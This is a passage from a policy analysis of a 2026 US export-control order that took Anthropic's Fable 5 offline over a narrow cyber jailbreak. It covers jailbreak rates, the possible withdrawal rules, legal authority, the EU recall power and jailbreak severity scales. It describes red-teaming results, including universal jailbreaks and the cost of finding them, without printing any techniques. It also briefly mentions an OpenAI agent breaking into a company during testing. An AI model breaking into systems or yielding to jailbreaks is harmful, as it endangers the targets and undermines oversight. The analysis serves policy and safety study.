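Gray Swan also publishes tests of models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. As of December, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon, both from November. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These tests don't cover hacking, and a break rate doesn't measure how much an answer would help an attacker. That doesn't matter for the first premise, because the rule in the second premise doesn't require the jailbreak to be dangerous.

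These results make it likely that every model has a narrow jailbreak, though nobody can prove it. A rule that withdrew any model with one would therefore remove practically all of them, as Anthropic said.

### Which rule the government may have held

The government hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders have to infer its rule from what officials told reporters and how they treated other models. The table compares four possible rules with what happened to three models. It relies on officials' claims about which models had reached the level of Mythos.

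| Withdraw a model if it has a narrow jailbreak and... | Fable 5 in June | GPT-5.6 Sol in July | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no further condition) | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| its hacking skills reach the level of Mythos | Withdraw | Withdraw | Keep |
| it reaches that level and the developer has not repaired the known jailbreaks | Withdraw | Keep | Keep |
| it reaches that level and the developer launched it without the government's agreement | Withdraw, if officials are right about the launch | Keep | Keep |
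| *What happened* | *Offline until 1 July* | *Went on sale on 9 July* | *Stayed on sale* |

Only the third and fourth rules fit all three cases, and the public evidence doesn't favour either. David Sacks's account, in which officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, suggests the third. The complaint that Anthropic had not honoured the executive order suggests the fourth. Officials may instead have had no general rule and reacted to one company they distrusted.

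Neither of these narrower rules would halt all deployments. A developer could keep its model on sale by fixing known jailbreaks or by getting the government's agreement first. Anthropic's argument is sound against the broadest rule, but it doesn't refute the narrower ones, which officials more plausibly held. Anthropic may have had no way of knowing on 12 June which rule officials had in mind.

The third rule is narrower, but it would still take a model offline whenever a known jailbreak had not been fixed. If a new jailbreak turned up every two weeks and each fix took five days, customers would lose the model for more than a third of the year, and few businesses could rely on it.

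A rule limited to models as capable as Mythos would cover more models as the industry advanced. In June, officials said that only Anthropic's models had reached that level. Two weeks later, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to a source, OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. If officials kept the threshold fixed, the rule would eventually cover every frontier model and have nearly the effect Anthropic predicted. If they instead raised it as models improved, so that the rule applied only to the most capable one, the leading developer could have its model recalled over a minor jailbreak while a competitor slightly behind it sold a model with hundreds of serious ones.

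Anthropic may not have been as far ahead in June as officials claimed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes an AI Security Institute evaluation from before the June order in which neither model could complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Kahn reports that Mythos had completed both of the institute's practice ranges by June, so it had probably moved ahead again.

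The same evaluation produced the six-hour universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step ones. The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well OpenAI's later updates worked. This jailbreak was far broader than anything Amazon is known to have reported, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

### How later models reached the public

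GPT-5.6 was the first test of whether the events of June had set a precedent. OpenAI told the government about its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and on 26 June it began a limited preview at the government's request. The preview was open to around 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo that Gold cites. He wrote on X that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

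The preview lasted 13 days, and the general release followed on 9 July (Engadget, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*). OpenAI disclosed the institute's universal jailbreaks the same day. It is unclear whether US officials knew about the jailbreaks when they agreed to the release, but they don't seem to have acted on them afterwards.

Officials could defend treating the two models differently. OpenAI had blocked the reported techniques before the public launch, whereas Amazon's techniques still worked on Fable 5 on 12 June. OpenAI also reports that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. And some users thought Fable 5 was the better model. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quotes the investor Matt Shumer, who found it "quite a bit better" on almost every task he tried. But Shumer wasn't testing hacking,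 and the administration considered Sol on par with Mythos, so it can't easily argue that Sol was too weak to worry about.

OpenAI kept its strongest cyber functions from the public, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. The safeguards in the public version of Sol block exploit-chain development and large automated searches for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders. The higher level includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained specifically for security work. When OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September, it again restricted the strongest cyber functions.

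There seems to be no public report of any authority ordering Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol offline over the universal jailbreaks that testers found in them. So June did not establish that a narrow jailbreak is enough to end a model's sale, or even that a universal one is. (Whether the government may treat companies this unequally is also a legal question.)

The order may instead have set a precedent that developers of the most capable models wait for the government's agreement before a wide release. Techzine, a Dutch technology publication, thinks the Fable 5 affair scared OpenAI into its gradual release. That is plausible, but OpenAI might have cooperated anyway, since the executive order of 2 June had already asked companies to submit their most capable models for review. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default.

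A delayed launch disrupts users much less than a withdrawal. Nobody outside the preview had built anything on GPT-5.6 by 9 July, so they had to wait for a better tool, but their work wasn't interrupted. If this practice lasts, officials will have less need to withdraw models, though they may still withdraw one when someone finds a serious jailbreak after launch.

### Fewer reports, or better ones?

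A developer can learn about most jailbreaks only if people look for them and report them. If a report can lead to a product's withdrawal, the developer has a reason not to invite reports. A company that expects ten reports a year, each with a 5% chance of leading to a withdrawal that costs $100 million (invented figures), has an expected loss of $50 million a year. It could avoid most of that loss by closing its reporting channel, though the jailbreaks would still exist.

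Reporting jailbreaks was already difficult before June. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting them. Both companies' programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements that cover even faults the company has fixed. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

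The two writers think fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a written record of a known risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. They also point out that developers grade the severity of reports themselves and have an incentive to grade them low. The threat of withdrawal gives a company another reason to call a serious jailbreak minor or to avoid learning how far it extends. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in more outside testing, but the terms of the programmes are easy to check.

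In Anthropic's case, though, the order seems to have improved reporting. After June the company opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can use without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic kept its stricter terms for weapons-related jailbreaks, which could do at least as much harm. But the channel doesn't pay for reports, so it does little to attract people who could sell a jailbreak to criminals.

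Anthropic's response, under intense public attention, is weak evidence of how other companies would behave, because it needed to convince officials that it took jailbreaks seriously. A developer that has never had such trouble may decide it is safer not to invite testing. Developers will probably have more reason to encourage testing, and less reason to keep quiet, if officials let a company that promptly reports and repairs a fault keep its model on sale.

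### Amazon and the next rival

Competitors have the opposite incentive. A company that wants a rival's model off the market can test that model as hard as it likes without testing its own. Since practically every model has a narrow jailbreak, a well-funded search will almost always find one. Under the broadest rule, and at FAR.AI's costs, a company could get Grok 4.5 removed from sale for about $58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278, plus the cost of building the tools.

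Amazon's position shows how hard it can be to judge the motives of a company that reports a jailbreak. Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic, sold access to Claude through its cloud service, and developed competing AI models. Press reports describe how its warning reached the government, but their only explanation for why Amazon tested the model is an unnamed source's claim that officials had asked for feedback.

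There seems to be no public evidence that Amazon wanted to damage a competitor. As an investor in Anthropic and a seller of Claude, Amazon also stood to lose from the shutdown. It may simply have thought that officials should know. It may also have wanted goodwill in Washington, but that is equally speculative. Amazon later worked with Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which doesn't suggest a lasting feud. Even less is known about why the other companies contacted officials.

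A rival's report of a jailbreak can be accurate, so officials can judge it without establishing the rival's motives. But they need independent, industry-wide testing, as CNAS recommends, and it has to include the rival's own models. Otherwise the companies that look hardest for faults in other companies' products will decide which models officials investigate.

### If the threshold is too high

A rule that almost never leads to withdrawal would also give developers a reason to build weaker safeguards. Safeguards cost money to build, and they annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they make the product less convenient for legitimate users. If officials never withdraw a model over a jailbreak, a competitor can avoid that expense and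 offer a model that refuses less.

The results for Grok and Gemini support this concern. According to Timm and colleagues, developers could prevent these failures with methods that other companies have described publicly and already use. FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. Competition and bad publicity were evidently not enough to make SpaceXAI close the remaining gaps by July.

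Weak safeguards at one company also reduce the value of strong ones elsewhere, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok. How much this matters depends on whether Grok can do the same work, which FAR.AI did not measure.

A low threshold can weaken safeguards too, if the rule applies to jailbreaks regardless of what they obtain. OpenAI's policy for Sol allows people to look for vulnerabilities in code if a human leads the work. Anthropic had chosen to block similar help in Fable 5, so Amazon's researchers had to get past its safeguards to obtain it. A user who gets the same answer from Sol hasn't jailbroken it, because Sol gives that answer on request. Under the broadest rule, Anthropic's easiest way to keep Fable 5 on sale would therefore have been to block less.

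Officials can choose a threshold between these extremes. FAR.AI has drafted a minimum standard, under which cheap and publicly known methods should not reliably get dangerous help from a model. It suggests that governments use the standard when buying AI services and deciding which models to test most closely, but does not propose it as grounds for withdrawal. If a regulator had withdrawn the models that failed the standard in July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have gone offline, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed on sale. If the regulator had also allowed adaptive attacks and the inside information that the AI Security Institute's testers had, Sol would probably have failed as well.

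## Who can order a withdrawal, and what must they show?

As of December 2026, no US federal law seems to expressly give any agency the power to recall an AI model. The Commerce Department used export law to get Fable 5 taken offline in June, but that law concerns foreign access to technology and sets no test for how broad a jailbreak is or what it obtains. Since August, the European Commission has had a recall power written specifically for AI models, though it would have to follow a fuller procedure than the Commerce Department did.

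### The legal basis of the June letter

Most export controls are published rules that apply to anyone who ships a listed item. Commerce Secretary Lutnick instead sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Through these letters, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something that previously didn't require one. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter was broader and covered every foreign person in the world.

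He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The first is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert cited by the Miami Herald said the department had never used that power before. The second is section 744.22 of the department's Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

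The second ground is much narrower than the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick used a rule about a few countries' intelligence services to restrict foreigners from everywhere, without saying which military uses he had in mind. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for worrying about those services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented. Officials could answer that a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade, since a Russian agent can open an account in Canada, but the same is true of almost any online service.

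The definition of a foreign person made compliance even harder. It excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States, so Anthropic would have had to sort its users by immigration status as well as citizenship.

### Whether using a model is an export

The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A Fable 5 user sends in text and gets text back, but never sees the source code or the weights, which are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic has released anything in that exchange.

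BIS's past positions suggest that it does not have the power to control remote access. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. They were still on its website in June. Harvard Law Review adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and it was still pending in June. Congress would probably not need the bill if BIS already had this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

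One of the government's two possible replies is that a foreign company can copy a model by training its own on the answers (distillation), so access amounts to a slow release of the model itself. Anthropic has often warned about this. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working back from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. With a lot of effort, a skilled engineer can turn object code into something like the source code, and the deemed-export rule still excludes it. It's hard to see why copying a model this laboriously should count as a release if copying a program that way doesn't.

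Rozenshtein raised the other reply, that individual answers could be exports. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. This theory fits the safety concern best, because an export would occur only when the safeguards failed. It would also make the breadth of the jailbreak legally relevant. A technique that obtains a few answers would justify controlling those answers, while a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that the safeguards were failing generally. Lutnick instead controlled the models themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that he didn't identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop.

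The order was easier to justify for foreign employees who handle the weights, since giving someone the weights probably is a release. Rozenshtein pointed out that Anthropic might have needed those employees, among others, to repair the safeguards.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Most lawyers who had read the letter were more doubtful, at least about applying that authority to ordinary users. No court seems to have ruled on it.

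### What the department had to show

Under section 744.22, BIS must find an unacceptable risk of diversion, and BIS decides what is unacceptable. It doesn't have to identify a defect, an attack or a victim. A narrow jailbreak could therefore be enough, but so could a belief that the model is too capable for foreigners to use, even without a jailbreak. Bloomberg reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

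Section 4817 is more demanding. It mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one form of interim control, which supports what Lutnick did. But it provides for controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which includes a period for public comment. That process must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how controls would affect research in the United States. Anthropic's point that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws would have been directly relevant to that process.

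Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the required process. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding, whether other companies' models had the same capability, whether the department had tested those models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hear them in a classified session.

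S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary, because "is informed" letters don't go through the process used for licences. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off every foreign user on its own, but a licence restoring access for even one of them would normally have involved all four departments. Kessler was describing BIS's usual practice, which doesn't settle whether section 4817 required more.

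The press obtained the letters of 12 and 26 June, but the assessment behind the order is still secret. Kessler said such assessments are the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, but he didn't give the results of the Fable 5 assessment.

### Review by an official or a judge

Anthropic could apply for a licence through an online portal, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The export rules also allow an appeal within the department to the under secretary in charge of BIS. Kessler held that post, and his superior had signed the letter.

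A lawsuit would have brought in an independent judge, but Anthropic would have had limited grounds for a challenge. American companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down a decision as arbitrary or poorly reasoned. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from such review, so Anthropic would probably have had to argue that Lutnick had exceeded his legal powers or violated the Constitution. The doubts about whether access is an export would support the first argument. A complaint that the jailbreak was too minor to justify the order would have been much harder to get before a judge.

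Anthropic chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. Anthropic had both models free of controls within 18 days, and a court might well have taken longer. But negotiating left the government's legal theory untested, so BIS can use it again. Kessler told the committee that developers were now aware of BIS's power to restrict who gets their models.

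Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that no existing export classification covers cloud-hosted AI models (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. There seems to be no public ruling on whether the order was lawful.

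Export law worked as a recall power in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell its customers apart by nationality. HSF Kramer notes that the company changed its privacy policy during the suspension to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, it could respond to a similar letter by continuing to serve Americans at home while it applied for licences for everyone else. The model might then stay online, and export law would offer no protection against an American criminal with a jailbreak.

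### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of new models. According to HSF Kramer, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before a public release so officials can check for advanced cyber capabilities and other security risks. Officials are to develop benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". HSF Kramer and the R Street Institute both report that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permit requirement. As of late June, the government had not published the procedures or definitions.

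Section 2(d) of the order provides for a clearinghouse in which several agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The Decoder described it as a body that could have signed off on Fable 5. Anthropic lists its participation in the clearinghouse under information sharing, next to its promise to notify officials of jailbreaks, which suggests the clearinghouse is more a channel for reporting flaws than an authority that approves releases.

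Ten days after the president disclaimed mandatory licensing, Lutnick required a licence from one developer. These actions don't strictly contradict each other, because an executive order that creates no new licence can leave existing export law unchanged. In practice, though, officials have connected the order to export law. Kessler said BIS could use its tools against companies that don't follow the order's pathway, and Lutnick announced in June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A developer can still refuse the review, but it now has reason to fear a licence requirement if it does.

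OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request was an early result of this arrangement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models. He also told the committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security, so it was unclear how soon he wanted those rules.

### Other US powers

Harvard Law Review considers whether the Treasury could have used its sanctions power instead. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of that power against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

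State law provides little more authority to order a withdrawal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state can seek fines for violations, but the act doesn't give it the power to recall a model.

In July, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a technology company during testing, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran proposed an explicit federal power (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). Lieu had also signed the June letter that questioned Lutnick's authority. He could consistently support giving the government the power to shut down a model while objecting to its improvising that power from export law.

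### The European Union's recall power

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models such as Fable 5. The European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have done so in June.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's own information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a developer to do one or more of the following:

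- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 3 defines a recall as a measure to get an AI system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled for those who already have it. A withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. These definitions refer to AI systems, whereas Article 93 refers to models, but the same meanings make sense for models. What happened to Fable 5's existing users was a recall in EU terms, so Anthropic's word for it fits European AI law better than American product law.

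Article 93 requires a serious and substantiated concern for measures to reduce risks, but for recalls it sets only the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it requires less evidence for a recall than for reducing risks, even though a recall is the harshest measure. The EU's courts would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The Commission would then have to explain why a repair was not enough.

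A narrow jailbreak could meet the test in some cases. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and requires a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale. If small, cheap models can write the same code, as Anthropic says of the Amazon finding, the risk doesn't come from an advanced model's special capabilities and the test isn't met. But the number of kinds of request a technique unlocks isn't part of the definition, so a jailbreak that only produced reliable attacks on software used across Europe could qualify.

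The procedure is also fuller than in the June case. The Commission must give its reasons, and the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The Commission can skip the response period when the matter is urgent, so it too could act on the same day it received an alarming report. The developer would still be entitled to know the reasons and could challenge them in court.

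### Recalls of ordinary products

American laws on ordinary products set tests based on how likely people are to be hurt. The last column of this table applies those tests to the Amazon finding as a thought experiment, since none of these laws covers Fable 5's safeguards.

| Law | Test | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods (Consumer Product Safety Act) | A defect that "creates a substantial risk of injury to the public", judged by its pattern, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk | Probably fails if weaker models give the same help |
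| Vehicles (federal motor vehicle safety law) | A defect that exposes people to an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | Probably fails for the same reason |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Class I | A "reasonable probability" of serious harm to health or death | Would need evidence that the technique works on much harder tasks |
| FDA, Class II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | Arguable while the harder tasks remain untested |
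| FDA, Class III | Harm to health is unlikely | Closest to Anthropic's account |

The FDA classifies recalls by how serious they are, but even a recall in the least serious class, Class III, requires a product that already violates the law. No US statute sets a standard for how well an AI model must resist jailbreaks.

Under the test for consumer goods, the number of products sold counts in favour of a recall, whereas Anthropic used its number of users as an argument against one. Both can make sense because different people are at risk. A toaster that catches fire endangers the family that owns it, so more toasters mean more potential victims. But a jailbroken model mostly endangers people who aren't using it, and its ordinary users lose access if it is withdrawn.

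That difference weakens the comparison with product recalls, though product law sometimes deals with deliberate attacks and failed safeguards. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 61,000 gun safes whose fingerprint locks could open to unregistered users. The gun safe is the closer parallel to Fable 5, since the contents were always dangerous and the defect was in the lock. But the safe's owners wanted the lock to work and would act on a warning. A recall notice would not stop someone who has jailbroken a model, because that person wants the safeguards to fail.

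The repair also differs, because Anthropic makes it on its own servers, though carmakers can now do something similar. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its Autopilot system and fixed most of them with an over-the-air software update. People kept driving the cars in the meantime. By analogy, the new classifier would have been the recall of Fable 5, and the outage was a further measure that officials needed to justify separately.

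### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February the Department of War (the Pentagon) labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and objected in particular to fully autonomous killing and mass domestic surveillance. It challenged the label in court, and the case was still under way in the summer, according to HSF Kramer.

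This history gives reason to suspect that the June order was a punishment. A federal judge had found that the government's earlier measures appeared designed to punish the company, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. Lutnick acted against one developer without a published threshold, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) says there was "bad blood".

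None of this shows why Lutnick signed the letter. He runs a different department from Hegseth's, and security concerns could also explain the letter, because officials believed that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. The National Security Agency's reported push for controls before the launch suggests that the jailbreak wasn't the only motive, but it points to worries about foreign access as much as to revenge. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month, so Anthropic wasn't their only concern. They still treated Anthropic more harshly, sending it a letter that threatened criminal penalties while OpenAI received a request. But OpenAI hadn't launched its model yet, and it agreed to the request.

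In American cases about retaliation for protected speech, a company usually has to show that its speech helped motivate the government's decision. The government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Its best evidence would be a technical comparison, made before 12 June, showing that Fable 5 was clearly more dangerous than its rivals. The unpublished assessment may include one. If that assessment covered only Anthropic's models, officials would find it harder to rebut the suspicion of retaliation.

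### Fast action and fair process

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." Anthropic has a commercial interest in any procedure that keeps its products on sale longer, but some officials and lawmakers without that interest made similar complaints. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

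No statute of the kind Anthropic wanted existed, and officials couldn't have waited for Congress to pass one if attackers had been about to use the jailbreak. Loveless defends a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, with officials stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. Some of the evidence may also have been too sensitive to publish, since a description of the technique could help attackers and a report about a foreign intelligence service could expose the source.

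Those are good reasons for keeping evidence from the public but weaker ones for keeping it from Anthropic, which already knew about the Amazon technique and regularly worked with national security agencies. The company said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. Officials could have put their main finding in writing and told Anthropic which repair would satisfy them, without revealing anything to attackers. Other regulators have to do something like this. The US vehicle safety regulator must give the manufacturer the information behind its initial decision and a chance to respond before it orders a recall.

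The need to act quickly also fades after the first few days. In his second letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He didn't say what would make safeguards appropriate for Fable 5, which had more of them.

In the US, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. A similar limit on emergency withdrawals would have let Lutnick act on the evening of 12 June, but required him to convince a judge by 26 June that Fable 5 needed to stay offline.

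## How severe must a jailbreak be, and what can be done before withdrawal?

To decide whether Fable 5 should stay offline, a judge would have needed to know how severe the jailbreak was, but in June 2026 there was no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic published a draft severity scale in early July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its own in November. Neither scale seems to specify a score at which a developer should withdraw a model. Developers can try at least six milder measures before withdrawal.

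### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Assessors give a jailbreak points on four axes and add them up.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools (0 points) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4 points) |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability (0 points) | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
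| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0 points) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Anthropic distinguishes capability gain, which concerns hacking expertise, from ease of weaponisation, which concerns expertise in using AI models. A technique that took a week of expert prompting but produced an attack few human experts could write would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

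The total places the jailbreak in one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless, tutorial-style example of a common database attack is CJS-0.

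Adding the points makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. If every point tripled it (an invented factor), a jailbreak with 3 points for capability gain and 2 for breadth would be 3⁵, or 243, times as dangerous as one with no points. But zero points on such a scale would multiply the danger by one, not eliminate it, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still collect points for being broad, easy to use and well known. Anthropic avoids this with a rule that if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

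Otherwise the total is a minimum. Assessors may raise the band but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A single output is severe enough to demand a response, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, because it exploits a fundamental capability of the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to create a much greater risk.

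The provision for combinations may be hard to use. A jailbreak that adds nothing by itself might supply the missing step in an attack that combines several jailbreaks. But if the zero-gain rule is read literally, the assessment ends before anyone considers the combination.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 has nearly the same four components. Assessors score each from 0 to 3, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware).

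| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | The jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack work, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort, and the attack task is automated |
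| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two "ease" components measure likelihood. Assessors add the results to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain acts as a floor and a ceiling, which presumably means a large gain guarantees a minimum rating and a small one caps the rating. According to the Forum, a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but the platform's ordinary policies and standard security ratings are enough to deal with it.

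The Forum apparently limits the rating by capability gain in both directions, a tighter constraint than Anthropic's, whose assessors can raise a score for any good reason. Anthropic gives no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, whereas a low discoverability score on the Forum's scale, as Tom's Hardware describes it, depends on how much money, access or equipment the search requires.

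This difference affects the Amazon case. On 12 June a trusted reporter had the technique, which suggests zero points on Anthropic's scale. But the technique was simple, and researchers had found it within two days, so an assessor could argue that it was easy enough to count as public. The Forum's wording more clearly supports a high score.

The Forum advises people not to rely on version 1.0 of the framework yet, and invited comments until 21 December 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the framework will first be tested on different jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware has no confirmation that the company helped write the framework.

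### Scoring Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the capability gain from finding the flaw is high in December 2021 and zero today, so a jailbreak that found it now would be CJS-0. In 2021, a technique that found only Log4Shell would have scored zero for breadth, and its total might have been too low for a flaw in software used almost everywhere. Assessors could then have raised the band because of that single output.

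The next table scores the Amazon finding with the Forum's components under three assumptions. The scores are rough, unofficial estimates based on public accounts of the finding as it stood on 12 June.

| Component | Anthropic's account | If there was a small gain | Officials' strongest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Capability scope | Not counted | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | Not counted | 1 | 1 |
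| Ease of discovery | Not counted | 2 | 2 |
| **Total (out of 12)** | **0** | **5** | **9** |

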